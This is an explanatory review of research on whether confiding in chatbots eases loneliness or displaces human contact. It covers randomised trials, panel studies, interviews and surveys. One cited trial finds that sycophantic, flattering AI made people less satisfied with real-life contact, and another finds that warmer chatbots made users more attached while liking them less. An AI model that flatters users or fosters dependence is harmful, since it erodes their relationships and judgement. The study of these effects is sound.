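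The effect on loneliness depended on how the researchers instructed the chatbot to behave, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. A chatbot told to be useless had no effect, and one told to be helpful but not empathetic reduced loneliness a little. A friendly, empathetic chatbot reduced it the most, about as much as talking to another person did. In a further experiment, people who talked with a chatbot for 15 minutes every day for a week again reported feeling less lonely. In Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers, De Freitas and colleagues, call this relief momentary, on the scale of a day or a week.

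Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the relief lasts when people talk to a chatbot every day. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, they randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to three groups for two weeks. One group chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend. Another texted a first-year student they didn't know, and the third wrote one sentence in a journal each day. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by around 9% among those who texted a student and by around 2% in each of the other two groups. Only the drop among those who texted a student was significant.

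Students sent eight to ten messages a day whether they were writing to Sam or to another student, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so the human partners didn't help more by being more attentive. Li suggests that Sam helped less because it didn't need support in return, and people feel they matter when they can give support as well as receive it. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it directly. According to Metko in the newsletter *BrainPost*, the student pairs also met in person at the start, so each student gained an acquaintance in the same year whom they might meet again. That may have helped more than the texting.

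The results of De Freitas and of Li can both be right, because they measured different things at different times. De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt just after a conversation. Li and colleagues used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which includes questions about things like lacking companionship, before the study and on day 15. Suppose Ruth usually rates her loneliness at 40 out of 100. An hour with ChatGPT brings it down to 30, and by the next morning it has returned to 40. If she does this every day for two weeks, a researcher who asks after each conversation will record a ten-point improvement 14 times, and one who asks on the morning of day 15 will find no change.

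Li's students showed something like this pattern. Those who chatted with Sam reported less negative mood afterward than those who wrote in a journal, but by the end they were no less lonely. Relief has a lasting effect only if it changes something that persists, such as how many people Ruth can call. A chatbot could do this by giving her the confidence to phone her sister, but two weeks of chatting with Sam don't seem to have led to such a change for the average student.

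A much larger trial measured both kinds of effect in the same people. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, described feelings and showed an interest in the user. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model that either could or could not draw on earlier conversations.

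The warm versions improved people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points more than the cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month. The warm versions were also more engaging, by 11 points in the first session and 4 points by the twentieth. At the end of the month, people who had talked to warm and cold versions had practically the same emotional health (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (SD), give or take 0.05). Their social health, which combined loneliness and social connectedness, differed by 0.04 SD, which was not statistically significant.

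Although the warm versions became less appealing, people grew more attached to them. They reported an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people with cold versions did, and this gap widened over the month. They also reported a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation between liking something and wanting it, which researchers have studied in gambling and drug use. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person would come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That doesn't make them addicts, but people's wish to continue is poor evidence that the conversations are doing them good.

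### Humanlike chatbots and heavy users

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing *New York Times* word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health, or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

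On days 7 and 14, people who chatted with Replika did report more desire for someone to talk to or for support than those who played word games (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale on day 7). By day 21 the difference had disappeared. It might be a chance result, since the researchers compared several outcomes at several times. But if talking to Replika had satisfied people's desire for company, they should have reported less of it than the people who played word games.

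The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks after the trial, participants had kept up the word games more than the chatbot, Replika. For the average person assigned to use it, Replika seems to have been less habit-forming than the games.

Guingrich and Graziano give more attention to a correlation within the chatbot group. People who saw Replika as more humanlike, for instance by attributing consciousness to it, also reported that it had affected their relationships with other people more (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match). People who wanted more company at the start of the trial tended to see Replika as more humanlike, but people who were lonelier at the start did not. They propose that wanting connection leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, which in turn makes it affect their social lives.

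People were not randomly assigned to see Replika as humanlike, so this explanation is only one possibility. Someone who is enthusiastic about Replika might rate it highly on every question, including whether it seems conscious and whether it has helped with family and friends. The word-game group gives some reason to suspect this. People in that group who attributed more of a mind to the games also reported more effect on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33), and seeing Wordle as conscious is unlikely to explain much of that. Seeing Replika as humanlike was also not significantly related to people's scores on the separate social health questionnaire.

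Even taken at face value, the correlation isn't clearly bad. Guingrich and Graziano say it may be cause for concern, but the people who saw Replika as most humanlike mostly thought it had helped their relationships. Those users could be wrong, and their friends might have disagreed.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is a better test because it randomized how warm and humanlike each person's chatbot was. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones increased the impression that AI is conscious by 11 points and moved people's view of the chatbot about 14 points from "tool" towards "friend". Making a chatbot seem more humanlike therefore made people more attached to it, but after four weeks it had not measurably changed their average social health (their connections with others).

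In a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use text or voice chatbots, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. In the revised version of their paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, they report no significant effects of these assignments. But people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable. This second result attracted a lot of press coverage, but it is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot.

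Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, argue that distressed people may have used the chatbot more. They imagine a participant, Jonny, who starts out extremely lonely, uses the chatbot a lot, and improves, but still ends up lonelier than most. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which weakens this example. But the adjustment doesn't account for events during the study. If a participant's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, he might become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot doesn't affect his loneliness.

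Ophir and colleagues prefer to emphasise another finding from the first version of the paper, that participants were on average less lonely after the trial than before. But that isn't a randomised result either. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so nobody knows how lonely they would have been without one. People may sign up for a study when they feel worse than usual and feel better a month later anyway. The trial therefore doesn't support the claim that chatbots reduce loneliness or that heavy use causes it. Ophir and colleagues also acknowledge that the lack of clear evidence of harm isn't evidence that chatbots are safe.

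### Larger trials have found signs of harm

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that some studies linked AI companions to more loneliness, others to less, and others to no measurable change in social health. Two trials that came out later in the year are less reassuring than the earlier ones.

*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) reports the largest experiment, which took place in France. The researchers asked one group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice, while a control group carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, about half in each group (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). The AI group enjoyed the conversations, but compared with the control group they became lonelier and less satisfied with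 life and had more depressive feelings. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family in person.

This is the strongest evidence so far that confiding in a chatbot can displace human contact. The data on dinners are especially informative because whether someone ate alone last night is a fact, even if the researchers relied on her to report it, whereas her answers about loneliness depend on how she feels while filling in the questionnaire. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might reinforce a grievance or prolong brooding, and leave people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

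If brooding is the cause, the AI may not be entirely responsible. Participants had to talk to an AI tool and also had to talk about themselves every day. A daily diary might have had some of the same effects, but the trial had no diary group to test this. Kirk and colleagues' results fit this possibility. Among people who all talked to AI, those assigned to personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to politics (0.06 SD). But Li's journal writers didn't become lonelier, although they wrote only one sentence a day.

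Stanford researchers and their colleagues tested the effect of taking AI away in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with software blocking more than thirty such services. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely (0.10 SD) and reported more frequent in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). They reported no significant change in their emotional state or in how long they worked.

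Unlike participants in the other trials, the people in this one already used AI regularly, though mostly not as a confidant. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, people mentioned in about 8% of responses that they went to friends, relatives or colleagues with things they would otherwise have asked AI. In 19% of responses, they described seeking out more interaction in general.

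Chatbots may reduce human contact even when nobody confides in them. If Ruth asks ChatGPT instead of her mother how to get a wine stain out of a tablecloth, she misses whatever else her mother would have said. Since most ChatGPT use is practical, a study that counts only emotional conversations could overlook much of the lost contact.

People in the deactivation trial knew which group they were in, and someone paid $40 a week to give up AI may expect to see more of her friends, or may notice it more when she does. The one-day control group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Time spent socialising, the result that matters most for the diversion ratio, rose by 0.13 SD more in the 14-day group. This difference grew during the fortnight but could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.077).

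Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 SD. But 76% of that group answered the follow-up survey, compared with 66% of the one-day group, so the respondents in the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The 14-day group also reported still using AI less than the others, so the follow-up doesn't show that the benefit would last if people fully returned to their old habits.

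The trials differ so much in what they compare that they can't simply be averaged:

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Main result for loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, last experiment | About 400 planned per group | One conversation | No AI companion | Less lonely straight afterwards (*d* = 0.40) |
| Li and colleagues, in UBC Psychology | 296 students | 2 weeks | One-sentence journal, or texting a peer | Same as journal, worse than peer |
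| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | 4 weeks | Other kinds of chatbot conversation | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same AI | No significant difference (0.04 SD) |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 4 weeks | Life as usual | Lonelier, with more dinners alone |
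| Zhao and colleagues | 625 American ChatGPT users | 2 weeks without AI | One day without AI | Less lonely without AI (0.10 SD) |

The French result and the null results may well be compatible. With 155 people completing the trial, Guingrich and Graziano had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was around 0.45 SD or larger. Li and colleagues had about 100 students in each group, so their trial wasn't much more sensitive. The French researchers expected to be able to detect effects as small as 0.06 SD, according to their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). If a few weeks of daily personal conversations made people 0.1 SD lonelier, the French trial would detect it and the smaller ones would probably report no effect. Fang's and Kirk's trials were large enough to detect fairly small effects, but nearly all their comparisons were between kinds of AI conversation,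 so they wouldn't reveal a harm or benefit common to all of them.

The evidence so far suggests that a few weeks of assigned chatbot conversations don't reduce loneliness and may increase it slightly. A large effect in either direction looks unlikely for the average adult. The evidence that these conversations reduce time with other people is mixed and comes mainly from the French trial. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial of 1,364 people. Flattering AI made participants less satisfied with their real-life contact than neutral AI did, but didn't change how much time they spent with others.

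A slight effect could still matter if it applied to everyone. Suppose 10% of adults are lonely enough to need help, and loneliness follows a bell curve. If the whole population became 0.1 standard deviations lonelier, that share would rise to about 12%, or around a million more people in a country of 50 million adults. No trial has shown that such a shift would happen, but the possibility makes it worth measuring effects too small for any one user to notice.

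### Small doses, imposed by researchers

Participants in these trials talked to chatbots far less than the people who cause the most concern. Those in Fang's trial averaged just over five minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day. Guingrich and Graziano required ten minutes a day, or about three and a half hours over three weeks. Someone who talks to a chatbot for hours at a time could exceed either total in a weekend. Researchers can't easily assign that much use, because few volunteers would agree and because assigning it might be unethical if the researchers suspect harm.

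The trials are also short compared with the processes that might matter most, such as friends drifting apart over several years. When Zhao's participants gave up AI, loneliness fell more among those who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer, while their usual daily time on it made no difference. This could mean that effects build up over years. But account age was not randomly assigned either, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in many other ways.

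Some of the chatbots are also out of date. Li's chatbot, Sam, ran on GPT-4o mini, and Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, an open-weight model much weaker than the best commercial systems of the time. Current chatbots are better at conversation and remember far more about their users. They might comfort people more effectively and, for the same reason, replace more conversations with friends. The French study was closer to current practice because its participants used AI tools they chose themselves in 2026.

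Perhaps the biggest difference from ordinary life is that the researchers decided who would confide in a chatbot. Before Kirk's trial, 33% of the participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. (The 33% is another reason to doubt the seven-country survey's figure of 59% for Britain.) The trial had participants do daily what most had not done at all in the past year, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how people react when they choose to confide in a chatbot.

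*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people said whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned one or the other for a five-minute conversation. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had said they preferred an AI. A trial that assigns chatbots to everyone mixes these people with others who would have preferred a person, so it probably understates how good the conversations feel to voluntary users. It could also understate the harm, if voluntary users talk for longer and call their friends less.

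In the same experiments, talking to AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even if they had originally wanted a human. Shi and colleagues also reanalysed data from Fang's trial and found that daily conversations with AI had shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. So four weeks of assigned use may have had little measurable effect on loneliness while making people more inclined to confide in AI after the trial ended.

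The average result may also hide benefits to some people. Elizabeth Dunn, senior author on Li's study, points out that university students have many opportunities to meet people and that a chatbot might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. That person's realistic alternative to a chatbot may be talking to no one, rather than texting a classmate. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but a randomised trial among isolated people would be needed to establish whether chatbots help them.

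Finally, the trials do not measure any effects on participants' friends. Li's peer group is a partial exception because both partners in each conversation were students in the study, so the 9% fall in loneliness is an average over both. A conversation with Sam could have helped only one student, even if it had worked just as well.

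## What happens over a year to people who already confide in one?

Researchers use panel studies to learn what happens to people who choose to confide in chatbots, over longer periods than the few weeks of the randomised trials. In these studies, they question the same people two or more times.

Unlike a single survey such as Gallup's, a panel can show which change came first. Suppose researchers survey Ruth in January, when she is using ChatGPT more than usual but feels no lonelier than usual, and again in May, when she is lonelier. Her loneliness in May can't have caused her chatbot use in January. Repeated surveys also let researchers compare Ruth with herself, so it doesn't matter if she is shyer than other participants, as long as she is equally shy each time.

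However, loneliness that follows chatbot use isn't necessarily caused by it. Perhaps Tom told Ruth at New Year that he would move abroad in the spring. She talked it over with ChatGPT in January, and in May she was lonely because he had gone. In that case, the move explains both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

*Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months. At a single point in time, people who used ChatGPT to ask questions or seek advice tended to be lonelier, which was in turn linked to lower well-being. This link disappeared when the researchers looked at changes over the six months. They suggest that the effects may be short-lived. It is at least as likely that lonely people ask ChatGPT for more advice to begin with, and that the advice makes little difference to their loneliness.

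### Four surveys of adults in four countries

Folk and Dunn did find a link over time in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, but on only one of their two measures. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 adults answered at least one of four surveys, spaced four months apart over 12 months. Half lived in the United Kingdom, 28% in the United States, 14% in Canada and 8% in Australia, and their average age was 40. Only 979 answered all four, and another 466 answered three.

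Each time, Folk and Dunn asked how often in the past four months people had used chatbots for social purposes, such as getting advice on life decisions, having regular social conversations and seeking companionship. They also asked one question about how emotionally isolated people had felt, and used a broader measure of social connection.

On the single question, people who felt more isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. On the broader measure, feeling less connected also predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

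Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves. A few months of talking to a chatbot might change how isolated someone feels without changing that self-image. If so, the effect on isolation is real but fairly shallow, at least within a year.

Errors in the answers could also produce this pattern. Suppose Ruth is quite isolated in January, but she answers the survey on a good day and reports feeling only slightly isolated. Her real isolation leads her to talk to ChatGPT. In May she is just as isolated, but this time she answers accurately. In the data, she would appear to become more isolated after using the chatbot. A single question is more prone to such errors than a longer questionnaire, in which odd answers tend to cancel out. This might be why the link from chatbot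 use to later isolation appeared only on the single question.

Folk and Dunn also asked about life events that might cause both loneliness and chatbot use, such as moving house, a break-up or becoming a parent. According to Hedrih, a break-up tended to leave people feeling less connected four months later, but none of the events predicted more chatbot use. That finding makes some alternative explanations less likely. However, a list of major events in Ruth's own life might easily leave out her friend's move abroad.

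If isolation and chatbot use each increase the other, users could spiral downwards, but the effect could also fade out. Suppose each extra unit of isolation adds a fifth of a unit of chatbot use, and each extra unit of use adds a fifth of a unit of isolation. After one round, an extra unit of isolation would have added only a twenty-fifth of a unit more. In Folk and Dunn's panel, average social use did not change significantly over the year, and the share of people who used chatbots socially stayed between 26% and 30%. This is evidence against a downward spiral for the typical user, though a few people could still have spiralled while others lost interest.

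Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory. Researchers who don't commit to one analysis in advance are more likely to find a pattern by chance, so someone needs to repeat theirs on new data.

### Character.AI users a year later

At any given time, most of Folk and Dunn's participants were not using chatbots socially. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,182 American adults who had already used Character.AI, a companion app, for more than a month. They questioned 439 of them again after an average of 12 months.

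Many Character.AI users confide in its chatbots even if they came for something else. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier survey by the same group, in which just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app. But among the 244 who donated their chat transcripts, more than 80% of the sessions focused on emotional and social support. The survey also shows how hard it is to interpret data from a single point in time. More intense use at first seemed to go with higher well-being, but among people with small social networks it went with lower well-being.

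About a quarter of the panel members who returned after a year (108 of 439) had stopped using the app. Among the 331 who still used it, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used the app more intensively at the start also confided in it more a year later, even after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for how much these users had confided before. Average use can stay flat, as it did in Folk and Dunn's panel, even if a minority grows more involved, because some users quit while others become more attached.

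Zhang and colleagues then tested for displacement. They measured engagement with the app in three ways. *Interaction intensity* combined daily time with answers to questions such as whether the chatbots had become part of a person's routine. *Companionship use* was based on people's own descriptions of the relationship, and *self-disclosure* was based on questions about how easily they opened up to the chatbots. At follow-up, they also asked how much time people had spent with others in person each day in the past week, and measured well-being with six questions.

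They report the links as standardised coefficients. A coefficient of −0.17 means that people one standard deviation higher on the first measure were, on average, 0.17 standard deviations lower on the second, after adjustment for factors such as age and relationship status. People who were more engaged with the app spent less time with others, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Multiplying the two links gives the *indirect effect*, the part of the association between engagement and well-being that runs through time with other people:

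| Engagement at follow-up | Link to in-person time | Link from in-person time to well-being | Indirect effect (product) | Remaining link to well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.024 | −0.06 |
| Companionship use | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.021 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.023 | −0.05 |

An indirect effect of −0.02 is tiny. It would move someone from the middle of the group to a position above about 49% of it. By Zhang and colleagues' own figures, lower in-person interaction accounts for less than a third of the association between engagement and well-being, though they write that it "mainly explained" the association. They base this on the remaining links not being statistically significant, but a coefficient can miss significance without being zero. Among the 331 people who still used the app, the remaining links for intensity and self-disclosure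 were both −0.11 and statistically significant.

For displacement, the link between engagement and in-person time matters more than the indirect effect on well-being. If Ruth sees less of Tom because of a chatbot, he loses her company whether or not her well-being suffers. The coefficient for that link, −0.17, is modest but seven times as large as the indirect effect.

### Does this show displacement?

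The main difficulty is that engagement, in-person time and well-being in this chain all come from the follow-up survey. Zhang and colleagues did not ask about in-person time at the start, so they can't tell whether anyone's had fallen, and for this link the panel is no better than a single survey. Someone who took up Character.AI because she had always spent her evenings alone looks the same in the data as someone who gave up her friends for it.

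Losing a job could produce the whole pattern. The question about in-person time covered time with classmates and co-workers, so someone who lost their job during the year would report much less. They would probably also be unhappier and have more hours to spend on the app. Unhappiness could also be the cause, if people who feel low avoid company and talk to chatbots instead. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for well-being at the start when predicting later well-being, which accounts for people who were already unhappy but not for those who became unhappy during the year.

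The link between in-person time and well-being also comes partly from how well-being was measured. Three of the six well-being questions were about loneliness, belonging and support from other people. Someone who sees friends often will tend to score higher on these even if their company doesn't improve her mood.

The evidence linking engagement to lower well-being is weaker when engagement is measured first, which makes the order of events clearer. Engagement at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later once the researchers accounted for engagement at follow-up. They also simulated levels of use between the two surveys by averaging the starting and final figures with different weights. Higher simulated use was always associated with lower well-being, but the association weakened as they gave more weight to use at the start. One would expect this pattern if only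 recent use matters, whereas if heavy use gradually wore people down, one might expect earlier use to matter more.

The study also lost 63% of its original participants. Most of them probably left for mundane reasons, since about 60% were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. But people who used the app more intensively were less likely to return, and so were people with higher well-being. Heavy users who were doing well were therefore especially likely to be missing, which could make heavy use look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues adjusted statistically for who returned, but they acknowledge that this can't account for reasons they did not measure.

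Finally, all the participants used one companion app, built around role-play with invented characters, whereas most confiding happens on general-purpose assistants. Someone who spends an hour a day with an invented boyfriend may see less of her friends for reasons that don't apply to Ruth and her draft apology.

The study's results are consistent with chatbots replacing some of the time that committed users spend with other people, and would be surprising if chatbots greatly increased that time. But they add little to the French trial's evidence that daily conversations with AI caused people to see less of friends and family.

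### What people in AI romances say about their partners and friends

Some users say they have given up conversations with people to talk to a chatbot, which coefficients can't show. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 young adults who had dated an AI. A 23-year-old woman told them she now turned to her AI partner first for emotional support and was less interested in talking to her boyfriend. "He's probably the biggest victim of that," she said, though she didn't think it was a big problem. A 20-year-old said she could probably accept a loveless marriage arranged by her family because she had already had an ideal relationship with an AI.

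Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language online community who were in ongoing romantic relationships with AI for *The AI Amplifier Effect*. At least eight said that relying on AI had made them less motivated to spend time with friends and family. One now sends photos of beautiful scenery or good food to her AI partner first. Another said that she uses the AI as a substitute when her friends don't satisfy her. She reported that her partner, her friends and her therapist had all noticed that she had changed for the worse.

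Interviews like these are good evidence that displacement happens to some people. They suggest it happens because users get into the habit of going first to the AI, which answers at once while friends are busy. A survey question about hours spent with others wouldn't capture the photographs.

But we can't tell from interviews how common this is. The figure of eight out of 30, or 27%, shouldn't be applied to all chatbot users, or even to everyone with an AI partner. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their experiences. Pang and colleagues chose people who were still in AI relationships, so they would have missed anyone who had left an AI for a human partner. People also don't always know what they would otherwise have done. The 23-year-old might have lost interest in her boyfriend anyway, and the researchers did not interview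 him.

Online posts don't reliably show how often AI companions replace human relationships or help people practise for them. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI companions. Only 1.1% of the posts, or about 17, explicitly described replacing human relationships, and 0.1%, or one or two, described using AI as practice for them. Another 4.1% came from people whose human partners knew about the AI, and 0.7% from people who kept it secret. These figures are low partly because most people were writing about something else. Someone posting about her AI boyfriend has little reason to mention whether she phones her friends more or less than before.

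### Practice, confidence and difficult conversations

The same interviews also contain examples of complement, sometimes from the same people. A 21-year-old woman told Chen and Hiniker that while studying for exams, she stopped joining calls with her friends and spent her nights texting a Replika chatbot. She later called the relationship "a trial run". The chatbot had kept telling her that she was funny and should talk to people, and when she started college she made many good friends whom she might otherwise have felt too awkward to approach. A researcher measuring her social life would have found displacement during the exams but complement that autumn.

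Other participants described learning skills that they used with people. One said she had learned to tell a boyfriend when he upset her, instead of keeping quiet until she exploded. Another had become more patient when people around her lashed out, but found it harder to comfort anyone, since she had grown used to receiving comfort without giving it. Pang and colleagues interviewed one participant whose relationship with a human partner improved after the AI relieved some stress, and another who got back in touch with old friends by sharing songs she had made with her AI.

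These accounts need the same caution as the accounts of displacement. Starting college makes many people more sociable, and someone who enjoys her chatbot may credit it with changes that would have happened anyway. People who have had to defend an AI relationship to friends may also be keen to mention its benefits.

Pang and colleagues explain the mixed results with an "AI amplifier effect". They propose that an AI partner intensifies users' existing tendencies, so that people who are trying to recover grow more confident and people who are avoiding others withdraw further. This is plausible, but it can explain almost any result if a user's tendency is inferred from whether she improved or got worse. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure these tendencies before people start using the AI and then predict who will benefit.

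There is better evidence for one kind of complement, rehearsing a difficult conversation. Maheshka, Folk and Dunn tested this in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Difficult Conversations* (2026). As the Association for Psychological Science reports, they asked people to think of a tough conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, while the other half talked to AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Preparing did not affect how they rated the real conversation, suggesting that the chatbot's encouragement had not set them up for disappointment. Dunn thinks the main benefit is working out how to begin.

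Ruth's quarrel with her sister is this kind of case. The experiment suggests that an evening with ChatGPT could make her more likely to ring her sister. It does not show that rehearsing with ChatGPT is better than rehearsing with Tom, because nobody in the comparison group rehearsed with a friend. If Ruth spends 60 minutes with ChatGPT instead of 20 minutes with Tom, and then has a 15-minute call with her sister that she would otherwise have avoided, her human contact falls by 5 minutes. The diversion ratio is therefore 5 ÷ 60, or one twelfth. This helps her relationship with her sister but hurts her friendship with Tom.

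A panel study from China suggests that such benefits may depend on having other people to turn to. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 students three times over one semester, about eight weeks apart. Hu asked how supported the students felt when they used AI, for instance whether they felt cared for. Students who felt more supported by AI in the second survey were less lonely in the third, after adjustment for their earlier loneliness (coefficient −0.17). The link between the first two surveys was much weaker and not significant.

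The benefit was concentrated among students who had strong support from family and friends at the start of the semester. The coefficient was −0.29 for them and −0.02, or practically zero, for students with little human support. Perhaps AI helps students work out what to say to their friends, which would only benefit students who have friends. Hu did not measure how much time the students spent with others, so this is only a guess.

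Hu also found that students who felt more supported by AI became more anxious about social situations by the next survey (0.16), and that students with more social anxiety later became lonelier (0.23). Multiplying the two figures gives an increase in loneliness of about 0.04, much smaller than the reduction Hu found in the second half of the semester. Again, AI may not be the cause, since students whose anxiety is already growing may be the ones who find AI most comforting.

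There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Hu could not get a stable result from the kind of model that separates changes within each student from lasting differences between students, so the panel loses one of its main advantages. Oddly, human support at the start of the semester also barely predicted loneliness eight weeks later (−0.05) but strongly predicted it at the end (−0.45). If other researchers replicate Hu's overall findings, that would count against the hope that chatbots most help people who have nobody else, at least among students.

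## Does a chatbot lead people towards human help or away from it?

Rehearsing with AI seems to make people more ready for a difficult conversation, but asking for help may be different, because a chatbot offers some of the help itself. Suppose Ruth has slept badly for a month and cries most evenings, and one night she tells ChatGPT about it. The chatbot might replace a person, if she would otherwise have told Tom or her doctor and now feels well enough to tell neither. It might provide help without replacing anyone, if she would otherwise have told nobody. Or it might be a first step towards human help, if it persuades her that a month of bad sleep is worth a doctor's appointment.

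The number of people who use chatbots for support doesn't reveal which of these paths they are on. Imagine three towns, each with 100 people who used a chatbot for support last year. In every town, 60 of the 100 also asked a person for help:

| Town | Would have asked a person if there were no chatbot | Asked a person | Effect of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replaces people | 90 | 60 | 30 fewer ask a person |
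| Chatbot serves those who would have asked nobody | 60 | 60 | No change, but 40 have a chatbot instead of nothing |
| Chatbot is a first step | 40 | 60 | 20 more ask a person |

A survey would give the same results in all three towns, because they differ only in what people would have done without the chatbot, which no survey can measure directly.

In real towns, a chatbot presumably leads some people towards human help and others away from it. If it led 15 people each way, the total number seeking help would stay the same, but the 15 who stayed away might be much more ill than the 15 who went. Yearly totals also don't show delays. If Ruth sees her doctor in November instead of February, she still counts as having sought help that year.

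### Most users have someone else

A chatbot can't replace human help for someone who has no access to any. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports a September 2025 survey of 353 Americans who had used AI for mental health or emotional support. Asked whether they would have anyone else to turn to if they lost access to chatbots, 74% said they would, including 53% who had a strong network of friends and family and 22% who routinely saw a professional. Another 17% had no one else, though with so few respondents the true share could easily be anywhere from 12% to 23%. The remaining 8% said they don't use a chatbot for mental health, even though everyone surveyed was selected for having done so, but some of them may have stopped.

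Having someone to talk to doesn't mean that a person will talk to them. A large survey in England comes closer to showing whether young people do. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (2026), by Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, analyses answers from 24,132 students at schools and colleges, mainly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool, in the spring of 2025. Only 662 of them (2.7%) had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. Of those, 92.1% had also had some other kind of support, and 46.1% had used health or social care services. The researchers conclude that chatbots supplement other support rather than replace it.

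The 92.1% figure overstates human help a little, because it counts students whose only other support came from elsewhere online. About 16.5% of the chatbot users relied entirely on online sources, including 52 students who used only AI. The other 83% or so had help from friends, family, school, the community or formal services. That is still a large majority, but the share could be this high even if chatbots were replacing conversations with people. A student who spoke to her mother once and to ChatGPT thirty times would count as having both kinds of support, even if she would otherwise have spoken to her mother ten times.

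The students in this survey may also have had more serious problems than most people who confide in chatbots. They chose AI from a list of sources of mental health support that ranged from websites to specialist services. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about a row with her boyfriend might not have thought of that as mental health support. The students who chose AI were more likely than others to be lonely, to have symptoms of depression or anxiety, and to have harmed themselves, so they had more reason to be in contact with services.

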